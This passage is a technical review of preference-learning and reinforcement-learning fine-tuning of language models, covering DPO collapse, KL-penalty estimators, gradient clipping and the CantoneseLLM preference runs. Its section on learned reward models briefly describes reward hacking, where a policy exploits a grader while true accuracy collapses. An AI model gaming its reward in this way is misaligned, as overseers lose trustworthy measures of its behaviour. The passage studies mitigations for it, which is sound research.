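Earlier work had found that a model can get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* followed a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model moved away from the reference, accuracy kept rising and the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes that such a gap can arise when probability moves to worse responses outside the data, as it did in the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues.

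Li and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and response quality across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback. Each run generated one response to each of 300 held-out prompts, and two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, compared these with the base model's responses. Runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to win fewer of these comparisons, with a rank correlation between accuracy and win rate of −0.78 for Skywork and −0.79 for ArmoRM.

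Most of that correlation comes from the difference between two groups of runs. The DPO runs and those with a full-strength likelihood term on the chosen response ranked 63 or 64 per cent of pairs correctly but won 64 to 68 per cent of comparisons under Skywork. Eleven other runs ranked 67 to 76 per cent correctly and won at most 26 per cent. Within those eleven, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3. High ranking accuracy was thus a bad sign when comparing different losses, but it is a weak guide to which of two damaged models is worse.

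### Hiding and penalising the offset

The remedy combines *centring* with penalties on the offset. Centring subtracts the offset from the hidden vectors before computing the rejected responses' scores, and treats the subtracted value as a constant. Increasing the offset then no longer lowers those scores, so it no longer reduces the loss. The penalties either shorten the offset or limit how far it raises any token's score. On the driving data, Li and colleagues also kept a likelihood term on the best response.

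With the remedy, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did not develop a well at three times the base budget. Neither did Mistral-7B at the base budget, where it had collapsed without the remedy. Six times the base budget was tested only on two OLMo models, and in these probability escaped by other routes. A further penalty on the position-specific part of the shift closed those routes in OLMo-3 but not in OLMo-2.

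Centring usually lowered ranking accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the largest drop was 3.1 points, in one run of Gemma-2-9B. It also needs the base model's hidden vectors for every batch, so it requires an extra forward pass, much like the one DPO makes through its reference model.

It is less clear whether the full remedy improves the text more than the likelihood term alone. On Llama-2 at three times the budget, the likelihood term alone left 71 per cent of the released probability in a well, but only 2 per cent of samples were degenerate, compared with 6 to 12 per cent under the full remedy. Li and colleagues found that the well can move to positions after the answer, where the likelihood term has no effect. On UltraFeedback, the full remedy won 65 per cent of comparisons, the likelihood term alone won 64 per cent, and centring without the likelihood term won 20 per cent.

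Li and colleagues ran each of the two main Llama-2 settings with three seeds, both with and without the remedy, and the results agree. Every other result comes from one seed. They tuned the penalties on the driving data. In their comparison of losses, only the two SimPO runs on Llama-3-8B started from a fine-tuned model.

### Would a KL penalty or gradient clipping help?

Li and colleagues report no test of either safeguard, so what follows is inference.

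A KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples does not cancel between two responses, unlike the reference model inside a ranking loss. In the three-token example, it rises from 0.02 to 3.7 as "textt" becomes as probable as "brake", so it would begin to resist at about the point where the vocabulary well forms. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) adds such a penalty to DPO in a method called HyPO. On Reddit summaries, HyPO lowered the final KL from 44.9 to 27.1 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 in a 2.8-billion one, and raised the win rates by four and six points respectively. It needs no new labels, but the policy has to generate text throughout training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled samples for the same purpose, adjusting the size of each update. Neither experiment tested whether a vocabulary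 well formed.

The average KL could fail to reveal that a model is already looping. The KL per token cannot exceed the samples' negative log-likelihood under the reference model, which Li and colleagues found to be low for collapsed runs. The first "textt" is extremely improbable, but after a line of them even the base model presumably assigns a high probability to another. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a KL of this kind penalises only text that is unlikely under the reference model, not the loss of valid responses. It would also miss a well that begins after the end of an answer if sampling stops there. However, *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning, lists rising KL as an early sign of repetitive nonsense.

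Gradient clipping is unlikely to help, because the offset builds up in the same direction over hundreds of steps. Under SGD, constant clipping would delay the well much as a lower learning rate does, but under AdamW most of that delay would disappear.

### What to monitor

The metrics that Hugging Face's DPO trainer logs by default are all computed from the recorded responses, not from text the model generates. The most useful one for detecting this failure is the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which fell by 11 nats per token in the Llama-2 run. But it rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B as that model fell into its "crash" loop. The margin gives no usable threshold either, since wells began to grow rapidly at margins of 13 to 27 nats in OLMo-3 and 44 to 59 nats in OLMo-2.

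A more direct check is to sample a few dozen responses at each checkpoint, count repetitions and measure the samples' likelihood under the starting model. Both measurements are needed because loops have high likelihood and incoherent strings have few repetitions. A judge independent of the training data can catch damage that both measurements miss.

The offset can give earlier warning. Measuring it requires two checkpoints and a set of rejected responses (Li and colleagues used 80). Its inner product with each token's vector then shows which tokens it favours. In seven of nine models, the eventual well token was among the eight most favoured before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues read this signal from finished runs, so nobody has yet used it to stop a run in time, and they don't report a false-alarm rate.

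## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning: two sets of experiments

Reinforcement learning routinely applies a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, a safeguard that Li and colleagues did not test. Lambert calls it the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that it is not dependable. In the first, runs with a high learning rate collapsed unless the penalty was strong enough to lower accuracy. In the second, the outcome depended on how the program estimated the KL divergence and where it added the estimate. One combination made models collapse at every β tried.

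Both sets of experiments use a program to check answers and reward correct ones, without a learned model of human preferences. Fewer tests have used a learned reward model, and their results are mixed.

### How the penalty enters a policy-gradient step

In policy-gradient training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and each response receives a reward. The update moves the parameters along A · ∇log π(y|x), where the advantage A is the reward minus a baseline. This makes responses with rewards above the baseline more probable and those with rewards below it less probable.

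Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates each response's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the group's average reward, from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the baseline.

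The KL penalty can be applied in the reward or in the loss, and the two choices give different gradients. In the first, the program multiplies an estimate of the divergence by β and subtracts the result from the reward, so the penalty changes the advantage but is not itself differentiated. In the second, the program adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. RLHF with PPO traditionally uses the first, and GRPO popularised the second.

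PPO and GRPO can also take several steps on the same batch of responses. From the second step on, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. The methods correct for this with the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and they clip that ratio:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 per cent.

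### Runs that collapsed under large steps

In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Their conservative setting used a learning rate of 3 × 10^(−6) and batches of 1,152. The aggressive setting used 1.5 × 10^(−5) and batches of 96, which cut the time for a run on four H100 GPUs from about a day to about four hours. Each run took 100 steps with Adam, and the results cover five seeds. The main runs had no KL penalty.

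Under the aggressive setting, GRPO and two relatives (Dr.GRPO, which drops some of GRPO's normalisation, and the basic method REINFORCE) learned more from each response at first. The accuracy of all three then collapsed to well below that of the untrained model and did not recover. The aggressive setting changes both the learning rate and the batch size, so it is unclear from these runs which change caused the collapse.

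Melo and colleagues then added a KL penalty to GRPO at several strengths. Only β = 1.0 helped prevent the collapse, and it lowered accuracy. A much weaker penalty can also slow learning. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write GPU code, a penalty with β = 0.001 made the reward level off. The developers instead controlled nonsensical output by clipping the gradient norm aggressively.

Ratio clipping did no better. The main runs took one step per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. Melo and colleagues therefore tested clipping by reusing each batch for two or five steps. The standard limit of ε = 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Tighter limits improved stability but reduced accuracy, especially with five steps.

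One reason is that ratio clipping cannot limit the first step on a batch, however large it is. Another is that a token past the limit gets a gradient of zero, so nothing pulls its probability back. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clipped objective with

ρA − (|A|/2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

which peaks at the same limit and pulls the ratio back from beyond it. They applied reinforcement learning on MATH directly to pretrained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, without supervised fine-tuning first and with β = 0. GRPO collapsed when it used each batch eight times, except in the seven-billion-parameter model, which lasted until 16. With the quadratic term, the three-billion model never broke down and the smallest one lasted until 16. The seven-billion model gained nothing on this measure, since it broke down at 16 with either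 objective.

### Does the gradient of the KL penalty explode?

Melo and colleagues see a more basic flaw in the KL penalty. Its gradient is the average of

∇log π(a|s) · (log(π(a|s)/π_base(a|s)) + 1)

over tokens a that the policy samples after text s. As the base model's probability for a token goes to zero, the logarithm goes to infinity, and they conclude that the penalty can make the policy gradient explode. They support this with curves of the maximum gradient norm before clipping, averaged over seeds, and describe the norms under KL regularisation as unbounded. They give no numerical values, and a finite run could not show that a quantity has no bound.

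The logarithm grows very slowly. For a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 and the base model 10^(−8), it is log(5 × 10^7), or 17.7. Lowering the base model's probability to 10^(−16) only doubles it. The largest advantage in a GRPO group of eight is 2.6, when a single response is correct. At β = 0.1 the weighted penalty on this token would be 1.8, less than that advantage. At β = 1.0 it would be 17.7, almost seven times the advantage, yet β = 1.0 was the setting that helped to prevent collapse. The size of the KL gradient therefore seems unlikely to have made the runs with smaller β fail. A large KL gradient also lowers the probability of a token to which the base model gives almost no probability, as the penalty is meant to do.

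Larger values can also arise when the penalty is part of the reward for the whole response, because the log-ratios add up, so 1,000 tokens at 0.1 each give 100. The estimator that GRPO uses can produce large values too, because it contains a probability ratio without a logarithm.

Omitting the KL penalty can also raise gradient norms. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a run with two responses per prompt and no KL term performed poorly and had much larger policy gradients than the other runs. Presumably, a policy that has drifted into a bad region can produce large gradients with or without a KL term.

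### Masking tokens by curvature

As a remedy, Melo and colleagues propose curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), which predicts how each token would change the policy and discards the dangerous ones before the update. Predicting this for seven billion parameters would take far too much computation, so CAPO restricts the calculation to the last layer, which turns the vector h into token scores, and to the few dozen most probable tokens at each position.

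For each sampled token, CAPO first calculates the step Adam would take on the last layer because of that token. It then calculates two numbers. The first, m_F, approximates the KL divergence between the policy before and after the step. It equals ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the step and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the parameters. The second, m_H, is the predicted change in expected reward, calculated from the gradient and curvature of the objective. A token counts towards the real update only if m_F is below 10^(−4) and m_H is between −0.01 and 0.01.

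A simplified case, not in the paper, indicates which tokens this removes. If only two tokens are possible and the step is plain SGD, m_F is proportional to A²(1 − p)⁴, where p is the probability of the sampled token, making it about 100 million times larger for a token with p = 0.01 than for one with p = 0.99. The mask should therefore mostly remove improbable tokens, though Adam's rescaling reduces the difference in practice.

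The aggressive runs stayed stable with CAPO. They needed a thirtieth as many responses as conservative GRPO on MATH and a ninth as many on the average of eight other benchmarks. The share of rejected tokens peaked at about 8 per cent early in training and then stayed below 2 per cent. CAPO took 4.0 seconds of an average 135.8-second training step and used about 2 GB of temporary memory, whereas a KL penalty needs a full copy of the base model.

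However, the thresholds need tuning. Melo and colleagues searched for them by hand, and the limit on m_H that worked for REINFORCE was 200 times the one for Dr.GRPO. The estimate m_F is also rough. Its rank correlation with the measured change in the policy is 0.46 to 0.62, which may be enough for a filter that only has to catch the largest changes.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that every update improves the policy, but it does not apply to these runs. The theorem requires a *positive* lower limit on m_H, while the implementation also accepts tokens predicted to lower the reward slightly. For responses of 1,024 tokens and advantages of at most 1, the theorem would require a predicted improvement of more than 8,000 from each token, compared with the cap of 0.01 in the experiments. The evidence for CAPO is therefore empirical and comes from one base model.

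### Two estimates of the same divergence

Programs estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. If q is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

K1 = −log q and K3 = q − 1 − log q

K1 is the log-ratio used so far. K3 adds q − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples. This makes K3 non-negative for every token and usually less noisy than K1.

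Suppose that only two tokens are possible. Training has reduced the first one's probability from 0.1 to 0.001:

| Token | Reference | Policy | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.001 | −4.6 | 94.4 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.104 | 0.005 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.0997 | 0.0997 |

Both averages equal the true divergence, but 95 per cent of K3's average comes from a token that the policy samples once in a thousand draws. In a batch of 1,000 draws, there is a 37 per cent chance that this token never appears, in which case K3 estimates the divergence at 0.005, a twentieth of its true value. K3's standard deviation in this example is 20 times that of K1. K3 is less noisy than K1 only while the policy stays fairly close to the reference model.

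### Where the estimate goes decides what it does

An unbiased estimate of the divergence does not automatically give an unbiased gradient. The policy influences the average of an estimate K in two ways, through the value of K for each sample and through how often each sample occurs. The derivative of the average therefore has two parts:

average of ∇K + average of K · ∇log π

Adding the estimate to the loss produces only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling, while adding it to the reward produces only the second part.

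For K1 the first part vanishes. The reference model is frozen, so ∇K1 is just ∇log π, and its average over the policy's samples is

Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

K1 therefore applies no penalty on average when it is placed in the loss, but gives the exact gradient when it is placed in the reward. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) had pointed this out some months earlier and described K1 in the loss as adding zero-mean noise.

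The two-token example shows that both parts are biased for K3. The gradients below are with respect to the first token's score, and a descent step moves the score in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues derive the general formulas but do not work through this case.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Effect on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | −0.0047 | recovers slowly |
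| K1 in the reward | −0.0047 | recovers slowly |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | none, only noise |
| K3 in the loss | −0.0990 | recovers 21 times as fast |
| K3 in the reward | +0.0943 | becomes even rarer |

K3 in the loss follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token, which is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped that Fisch and colleagues used as a penalty. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but with a different strength.

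Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. The first token carries a penalty of 94.4 whenever the policy samples it, so the update makes it rarer. This raises q, which makes the penalty larger the next time the token is sampled. The effect is weak near the reference model, where K3 is close to zero, but it reinforces itself once a token has become rare.

Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the exact gradient, since 0.0943 − 0.0990 = −0.0047. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that a third estimator, K2 = ½(log q)², also has an unbiased gradient when it is in the loss and the samples are fresh.

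### Results by model and β

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses to each prompt and used the average reward of the other four as each response's baseline. The learning rate was 10^(−6), a fifteenth of the aggressive rate that Melo and colleagues used.

| Estimator and place | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
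|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | stable | stable |
| K3 in the loss | stable | stable |
| K1 in the loss | stable at 0.05, unstable at 1 | unstable except at 0.1 |
| K3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | partial or complete collapse at every β |

For Qwen with K1 in the loss, the paper describes the β = 0.1 run as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption.

Shah and colleagues attribute the instability of K1 in the loss to added variance. The algebra suggests a more specific explanation. Adding β · K1 to the loss lowers the weight on ∇log π from A to A − β for every response. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages here lie between −1 and 1, so at β = 1 no response has a positive weight. Each update then lowers the probability of every sampled response, even the correct ones, or leaves it unchanged, and the lost probability goes to responses the policy did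 not sample. The effect of subtracting β would cancel over infinitely many samples, but there are only five per prompt. This does not explain why Llama was unstable at β = 0.05 and stable at β = 0.1, where chance probably played a part.

The two stable configurations were not equally good. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by the following relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
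|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the unbiased gradient. A follow-up supports this explanation, because at β = 0.1, using K1 in both the reward and the loss, or K3 in both, also beat using K3 in the loss alone. But at the same β, K3 in the loss has a stronger effect on tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference model does. Accuracy fell as β rose under both configurations, so K3 in the loss may have done worse because it restrained the policy more. Tuning β separately for each configuration would settle this. The best β may also be below 0.05, or zero, since training without a KL penalty did best on a code-prediction task with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

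K3 in the loss is not always stable either. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained language models that fill in many tokens at once, and found that K3 caused severe gradient spikes because it exponentiates a log-ratio. With K1 in the loss, the policy drifted until its gradient norm grew out of control, while K2 stayed smooth.

### Training on outdated samples

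Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy in parallel, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. With these older responses, none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues tested the configurations on Countdown, a number puzzle, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. They also tested them on MATH, using Qwen2.5-7B at asynchrony level 10.

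Without a KL penalty, training became unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised it, while the other two configurations did not. The penalty was 200 times weaker than the one Melo and colleagues needed. One likely reason it was enough here is the low learning rate, since a weak penalty can correct slow drift but cannot undo a single very large step. K1 in the reward again scored higher on the final tests.

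The KL penalty can also be measured against the policy that generated the samples, which limits drift within a batch but not over the whole run. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used this kind of penalty with β = 0.04 in small models trained from scratch. Without it, GRPO collapsed on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and the error rose during training. In long runs, the usual penalty can restrict the policy too much, because it ties the policy to a reference model that it should eventually move away from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) therefore resets the reference model periodically.

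### What clamping K3 would do

Clamping K3 at a maximum, say 10, prevents values like 94.4. K3 reaches 10 when a token is about 14 times less probable under the policy than under the reference model. Clamping also prevents the overflow that an exponential can cause, as in the DiscoPOP loss. The effect of clamping on training depends on where the estimate is used.

When the penalty is in the loss, a clamped value has no gradient. The pull on the first token in the example would fall from 0.099 to 0.0001, so the penalty would have almost no effect on the tokens that the policy underweights most. When the penalty is in the reward, clamping would reduce the push away from the reference model from 0.094 to 0.010, but the push would still be in the wrong direction. The logged divergence would also be wrong, at 0.015 instead of 0.0997.

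Using K1 in the reward avoids the problem. Shah and colleagues list the settings that do this in three widely used libraries, veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

### Small β and a handful of correct answers

Even a correctly implemented penalty may fail to preserve variety when β is small. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines rewards that are 1 for a valid response and 0 for any other. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one valid response earns the same reward as one that produces all of them. With a small positive β, the optimal policy favours variety. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches the base model restricted to valid responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. The single-response optimum that Korbak and colleagues described arises when only one response has the highest reward,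 whereas here many share it.

A real policy may be unable to represent the filtered model, which requires the right probabilities at every branching point of every valid response. Repeating one response is easy to represent. If π produces valid responses with probability μ, its objective is

μ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As β shrinks, any advantage in μ outweighs any difference in KL divergence. The reachable policies with the highest μ tend to concentrate on a few responses, so training moves towards them.

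Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which are valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the first token is not available when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat a single token together had 97 per cent of the probability. At β = 0.1, one sequence had 97 per cent. Another policy of the same type was almost twice as close to the filtered model in total variation distance. However, getting closer to the filtered model can reduce accuracy. The policy that minimises KL(filtered model ‖ π) generates a valid sequence only about 39 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the collapsed policy.

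The argument assumes that the policy class excludes the filtered model, that it includes concentrated policies and that training finds them. Dymetman presents the result as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The first assumption may not be necessary, since a policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β because the early gradient led it towards a single sequence. Starting from a solution at moderate β reduced the effect.

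A rough calculation, which is not in Dymetman's paper, indicates how small β must be for repeating one long response to score better than leaving the reference model unchanged. If the reference model gives a valid response a log-probability of −60, always writing that response has a KL divergence of 60 and an objective of 1 − 60β. A reference model that is right half the time scores 0.5. Repeating the response therefore scores higher only if β is below about 0.008, and the threshold is usually lower for longer responses. The MATH runs of Shah and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 1, which are well above the threshold, but values around 0.001, common in reasoning experiments, may be below it.

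*AGPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β in that low range, using a method of the same name. On MATH, the model solved 77.2 per cent of problems in one attempt at β = 0 and 76.3 per cent at β = 0.001. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.6 and 96.3 per cent at least once, a share that should fall if its answers lose variety. Removing the penalty therefore did no visible harm to variety, although performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. The method learns mainly from wrong answers, so the result may not hold for GRPO.

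Preserving the filtered model can be undesirable when the checking program accepts some wrong answers, because the filtered model produces them too. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 kept the policy's mix of accepted answers the same as the base model's and lowered true accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

### Tests with a learned reward model

With a learned reward model, the policy can also drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly, which is called reward hacking. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this often happens when an error in the reward model flips the sign of an advantage, so that training reinforces a bad response. They give less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's last layer.

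The most direct test of the penalty comes from Çağatan and colleagues, who trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a learned reward model, once with the default KL penalty of the OpenRLHF library and once with none. Both runs used ratio clipping:

| Test | Before | With KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 6.5 | 21.8 | 22.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
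| IFEval (exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 81.3 | 68.3 |
| Average of six general tests, including GSM8K | 60.3 | 53.1 | 50.5 |

Neither model collapsed. Removing the penalty left the chat scores about the same or slightly higher but lowered the general test score by 2.6 points, mostly because of school mathematics. The training objective mattered more than the penalty. When the quadratic term replaced ratio clipping, the general average was 57.7 with the penalty and 57.2 without it.

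Collapse does occur with learned rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that adding a KL term is effective when RLHF training collapses early. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a set of measures including the KL term, limits on extreme rewards and a different way of averaging the loss extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The gain is therefore not due to the KL term alone. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, which suggests that errors in the smaller reward model caused much of the instability.

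The effect of β is hard to measure in such runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied β for PPO and a new method, but the reward did not rise steadily with the final KL divergence. The paper attributes this to substantial noise in training.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared gradient norm. They found that the reward model's accuracy was correlated with the gradient norm. In a run where a language model graded mathematics answers, the norm rose just as the policy began to exploit the grader and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. They argue that text which exploits the reward model lies at a sharp peak in the reward, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a great deal. The penalty steers training towards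 flatter regions, and in their experiments it did better than a KL penalty. It requires a second gradient calculation at each step, at slightly shifted parameters. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but tokens are discrete, and it does not rule out that the reward model is also wrong in some flat regions.

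## Gradient clipping at nearly every step: the CantoneseLLM preference runs

Gradient clipping limits the gradient norm with almost no extra computation, unlike the penalty of Ackermann and colleagues, and developers usually use it as a safeguard against rare spikes. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a DPO run in which clipping was active throughout, because the gradient norm stayed near 50 and the clipping threshold was 1. In a second run, on a smaller model, the norm varied over four orders of magnitude. Neither run collapsed or ended in NaN. Clipping was active less often in the second run but probably affected training more, because under AdamW its effect depends on how much the norm varies.

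### Two runs with the same settings

Cheng and colleagues wanted models that reason and answer in Cantonese, so they trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on Cantonese and Hong Kong text. Such models write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. After supervised fine-tuning disrupted this behaviour, the 8B model gave no reasoning in 64.5 per cent of its responses and the 30B model gave none in 13.2 per cent. The team then used preference training to try to restore the reasoning.

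Each model answered each of about 61,000 prompts four times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the answers. The researchers combined the grades with the language of the reasoning and the length of the response into a single score, then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. Both runs trained for one epoch with the ordinary DPO loss, β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 10^(−6).

| | 8B | 30B |
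|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 11,594 | 13,946 |
| Pairs per update | 16 | 32 |
| Updates | 724 | 435 |
| Pairs that differ in having a reasoning block | 88.1% | 1.3% |
| Typical gradient norm in supervised fine-tuning | about 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Gradient norm in preference training | volatile, at times near zero | about 50 |
| Final ranking accuracy on held-out pairs | 99.2% | 92.6% |

The 8B model ranked 98.5 per cent of held-out pairs correctly by step 100, 14 per cent of the way through the epoch. The remaining 624 steps added 0.7 percentage points. The task was easy, since a rule that checked only for a reasoning block, and guessed when that did not distinguish the two responses, would score about 94 per cent.

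Cheng and colleagues write that clipping was active at nearly every step in both runs. But they also report that the gradient norm in the 8B run began to drop repeatedly below the clipping threshold about a fifth of the way through the epoch, and that the logged norm was zero at some steps.

### Where a norm of 50 comes from

Response length alone can produce a DPO gradient norm more than a hundred times that of supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning normally averages the loss over tokens, while DPO sums log-probabilities over whole responses, and the chosen responses for the 30B model averaged about 3,000 tokens. Multiplying the fine-tuning norm of 0.37 by 3,000 tokens and by DPO's starting slope of 0.05 gives a rough estimate of 55, ignoring the rejected response and the noise in small batches. A clipping threshold of 1 that rarely matters in supervised fine-tuning will therefore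 often clip gradients throughout a DPO run.

The pairs that drove the training also changed while the norm stayed steady. The researchers report an implicit reward for each response, which is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, usually multiplied by β. Within the first fifth of the epoch, this reward reached about 95 for chosen responses in both runs. For rejected responses, it fell to −76 in the 8B run and levelled off at +23 in the 30B run. Chosen responses became more probable in both runs, so there was no likelihood displacement on average.

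These rewards imply average margins of about 171 for the 8B model and 74 for the 30B model if they leave out the factor β, and ten times as much if they include it. Even with the smaller margins, the slope of the DPO loss is 4 × 10^(−9) at the 8B average and 6 × 10^(−5) at the 30B average, compared with 0.05 at the start of training. A typical pair in the 30B run therefore contributed almost nothing to the gradient. Most of the gradient norm of 50 must have come from a minority of pairs that the model had not yet separated, including the roughly 7 per cent that it ranked wrongly.

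### How the models turned out

Cheng and colleagues judged the runs by what the models wrote. One test was HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong, Cantonese and general knowledge:

| Average score | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After preference training | 59.18 | 64.17 |

The 8B model regained half of what it had lost and improved in every category. It filled in the reasoning block on all eight open-ended prompts, whereas before it had left the block empty on six. The 30B model gained mainly on MMLU, an English general-knowledge test, where its score rose by 16 points. After supervised fine-tuning, a third of its MMLU responses had hit the length limit. Preference training cut that share to 8 per cent.

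Training also reduced the share of responses that gave only the letter of the answer, as the benchmark asks, from 70 to 10 per cent. On questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score dropped from 89 to 77 because many responses did not begin with a letter. The researchers trace this to their data, since they had required the chosen response to have the longer final answer and had given no credit for following instructions. The problem was not visible in the loss, accuracy or gradient norm, and they note that anyone judging by those curves would have called both runs successful.

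### Constant clipping under SGD

Under SGD, clipping at every step fixes the length of each update at the learning rate times the threshold, so β no longer affects the step size. For example, with a threshold of 1, if the initial gradient norm is 50 at β = 0.1 and 5 at β = 0.01, clipping reduces both to 1. β would have to fall below 0.002 before the initial norm dropped under the threshold and the step size depended on β again. Constant clipping would thus remove most of the slowdown at small β that Kruzhilov found with SGD. β would still affect how much each pair counts within a batch, because σ(−βΔ) falls faster as the margin grows when β is large.

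Cheng and colleagues do not name the optimiser for the preference runs, but it was almost certainly not plain SGD. With clipping at 1 and a learning rate of at most 10^(−6), 435 SGD updates could move the parameters by less than 0.0005 in total. A batch gradient norm of 50 at a slope of 0.05 implies a margin gradient of about 1,000, so the average margin would have risen by roughly 0.4, but it rose by at least 74. The same team used AdamW for supervised fine-tuning and Adam for reinforcement learning, so they probably used an Adam-type optimiser here too.

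### Constant clipping under AdamW

If every batch has a gradient norm of 50, clipping to a threshold of 1 divides every gradient by 50. AdamW cancels this constant factor, so the updates stay practically the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would also make almost no difference. Clipping therefore probably had little effect in the 30B run, even though it acted at every step.

AdamW cannot cancel the change that clipping makes to the relative weight of batches. Clipping reduces gradients with norms of 100 and 2 to the same norm of 1. Without it, the first would count 50 times as much as the second in AdamW's running average of gradients. Late in the 8B run, many batches contained only pairs that the model had already separated, and their gradient norms were near zero. A few batches still contained pairs it had not separated and produced large gradients, and clipping reduced only those. This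 protects the model if the pairs are mislabelled but slows learning if they are merely difficult.

Clipping also affects the size of AdamW's updates after a gradient spike. In the earlier example, an unclipped batch with a hundred times the usual gradient makes AdamW's step about 3.3 times its normal size. The spike then stays in the average of squared gradients and shrinks later updates. They are a third of their normal size fifty steps later and have barely recovered after 400. If ordinary gradients already sit at the threshold, clipping prevents both the large step and the slowdown.

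The same mechanism can weaken the slowing effect of σ(−βΔ) on a DPO run. Suppose the gradient norm falls suddenly from 50 to 5 as the model separates its pairs. Without clipping, AdamW's running average of squared gradients still includes the earlier, larger ones, so even 300 steps later its updates would be about a ninth of their former size. With clipping at 1, AdamW receives gradients of norm 1 both before and after the fall, so its updates don't shrink unless the norm drops below 1. In the OLMo sweep, too little slowing at small β was a plausible cause of the damage. Constant clipping could have a similar effect at an ordinary β by keeping the updates large for longer, although pairs with large margins would still count for less within each batch.

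### How clipping biases the average

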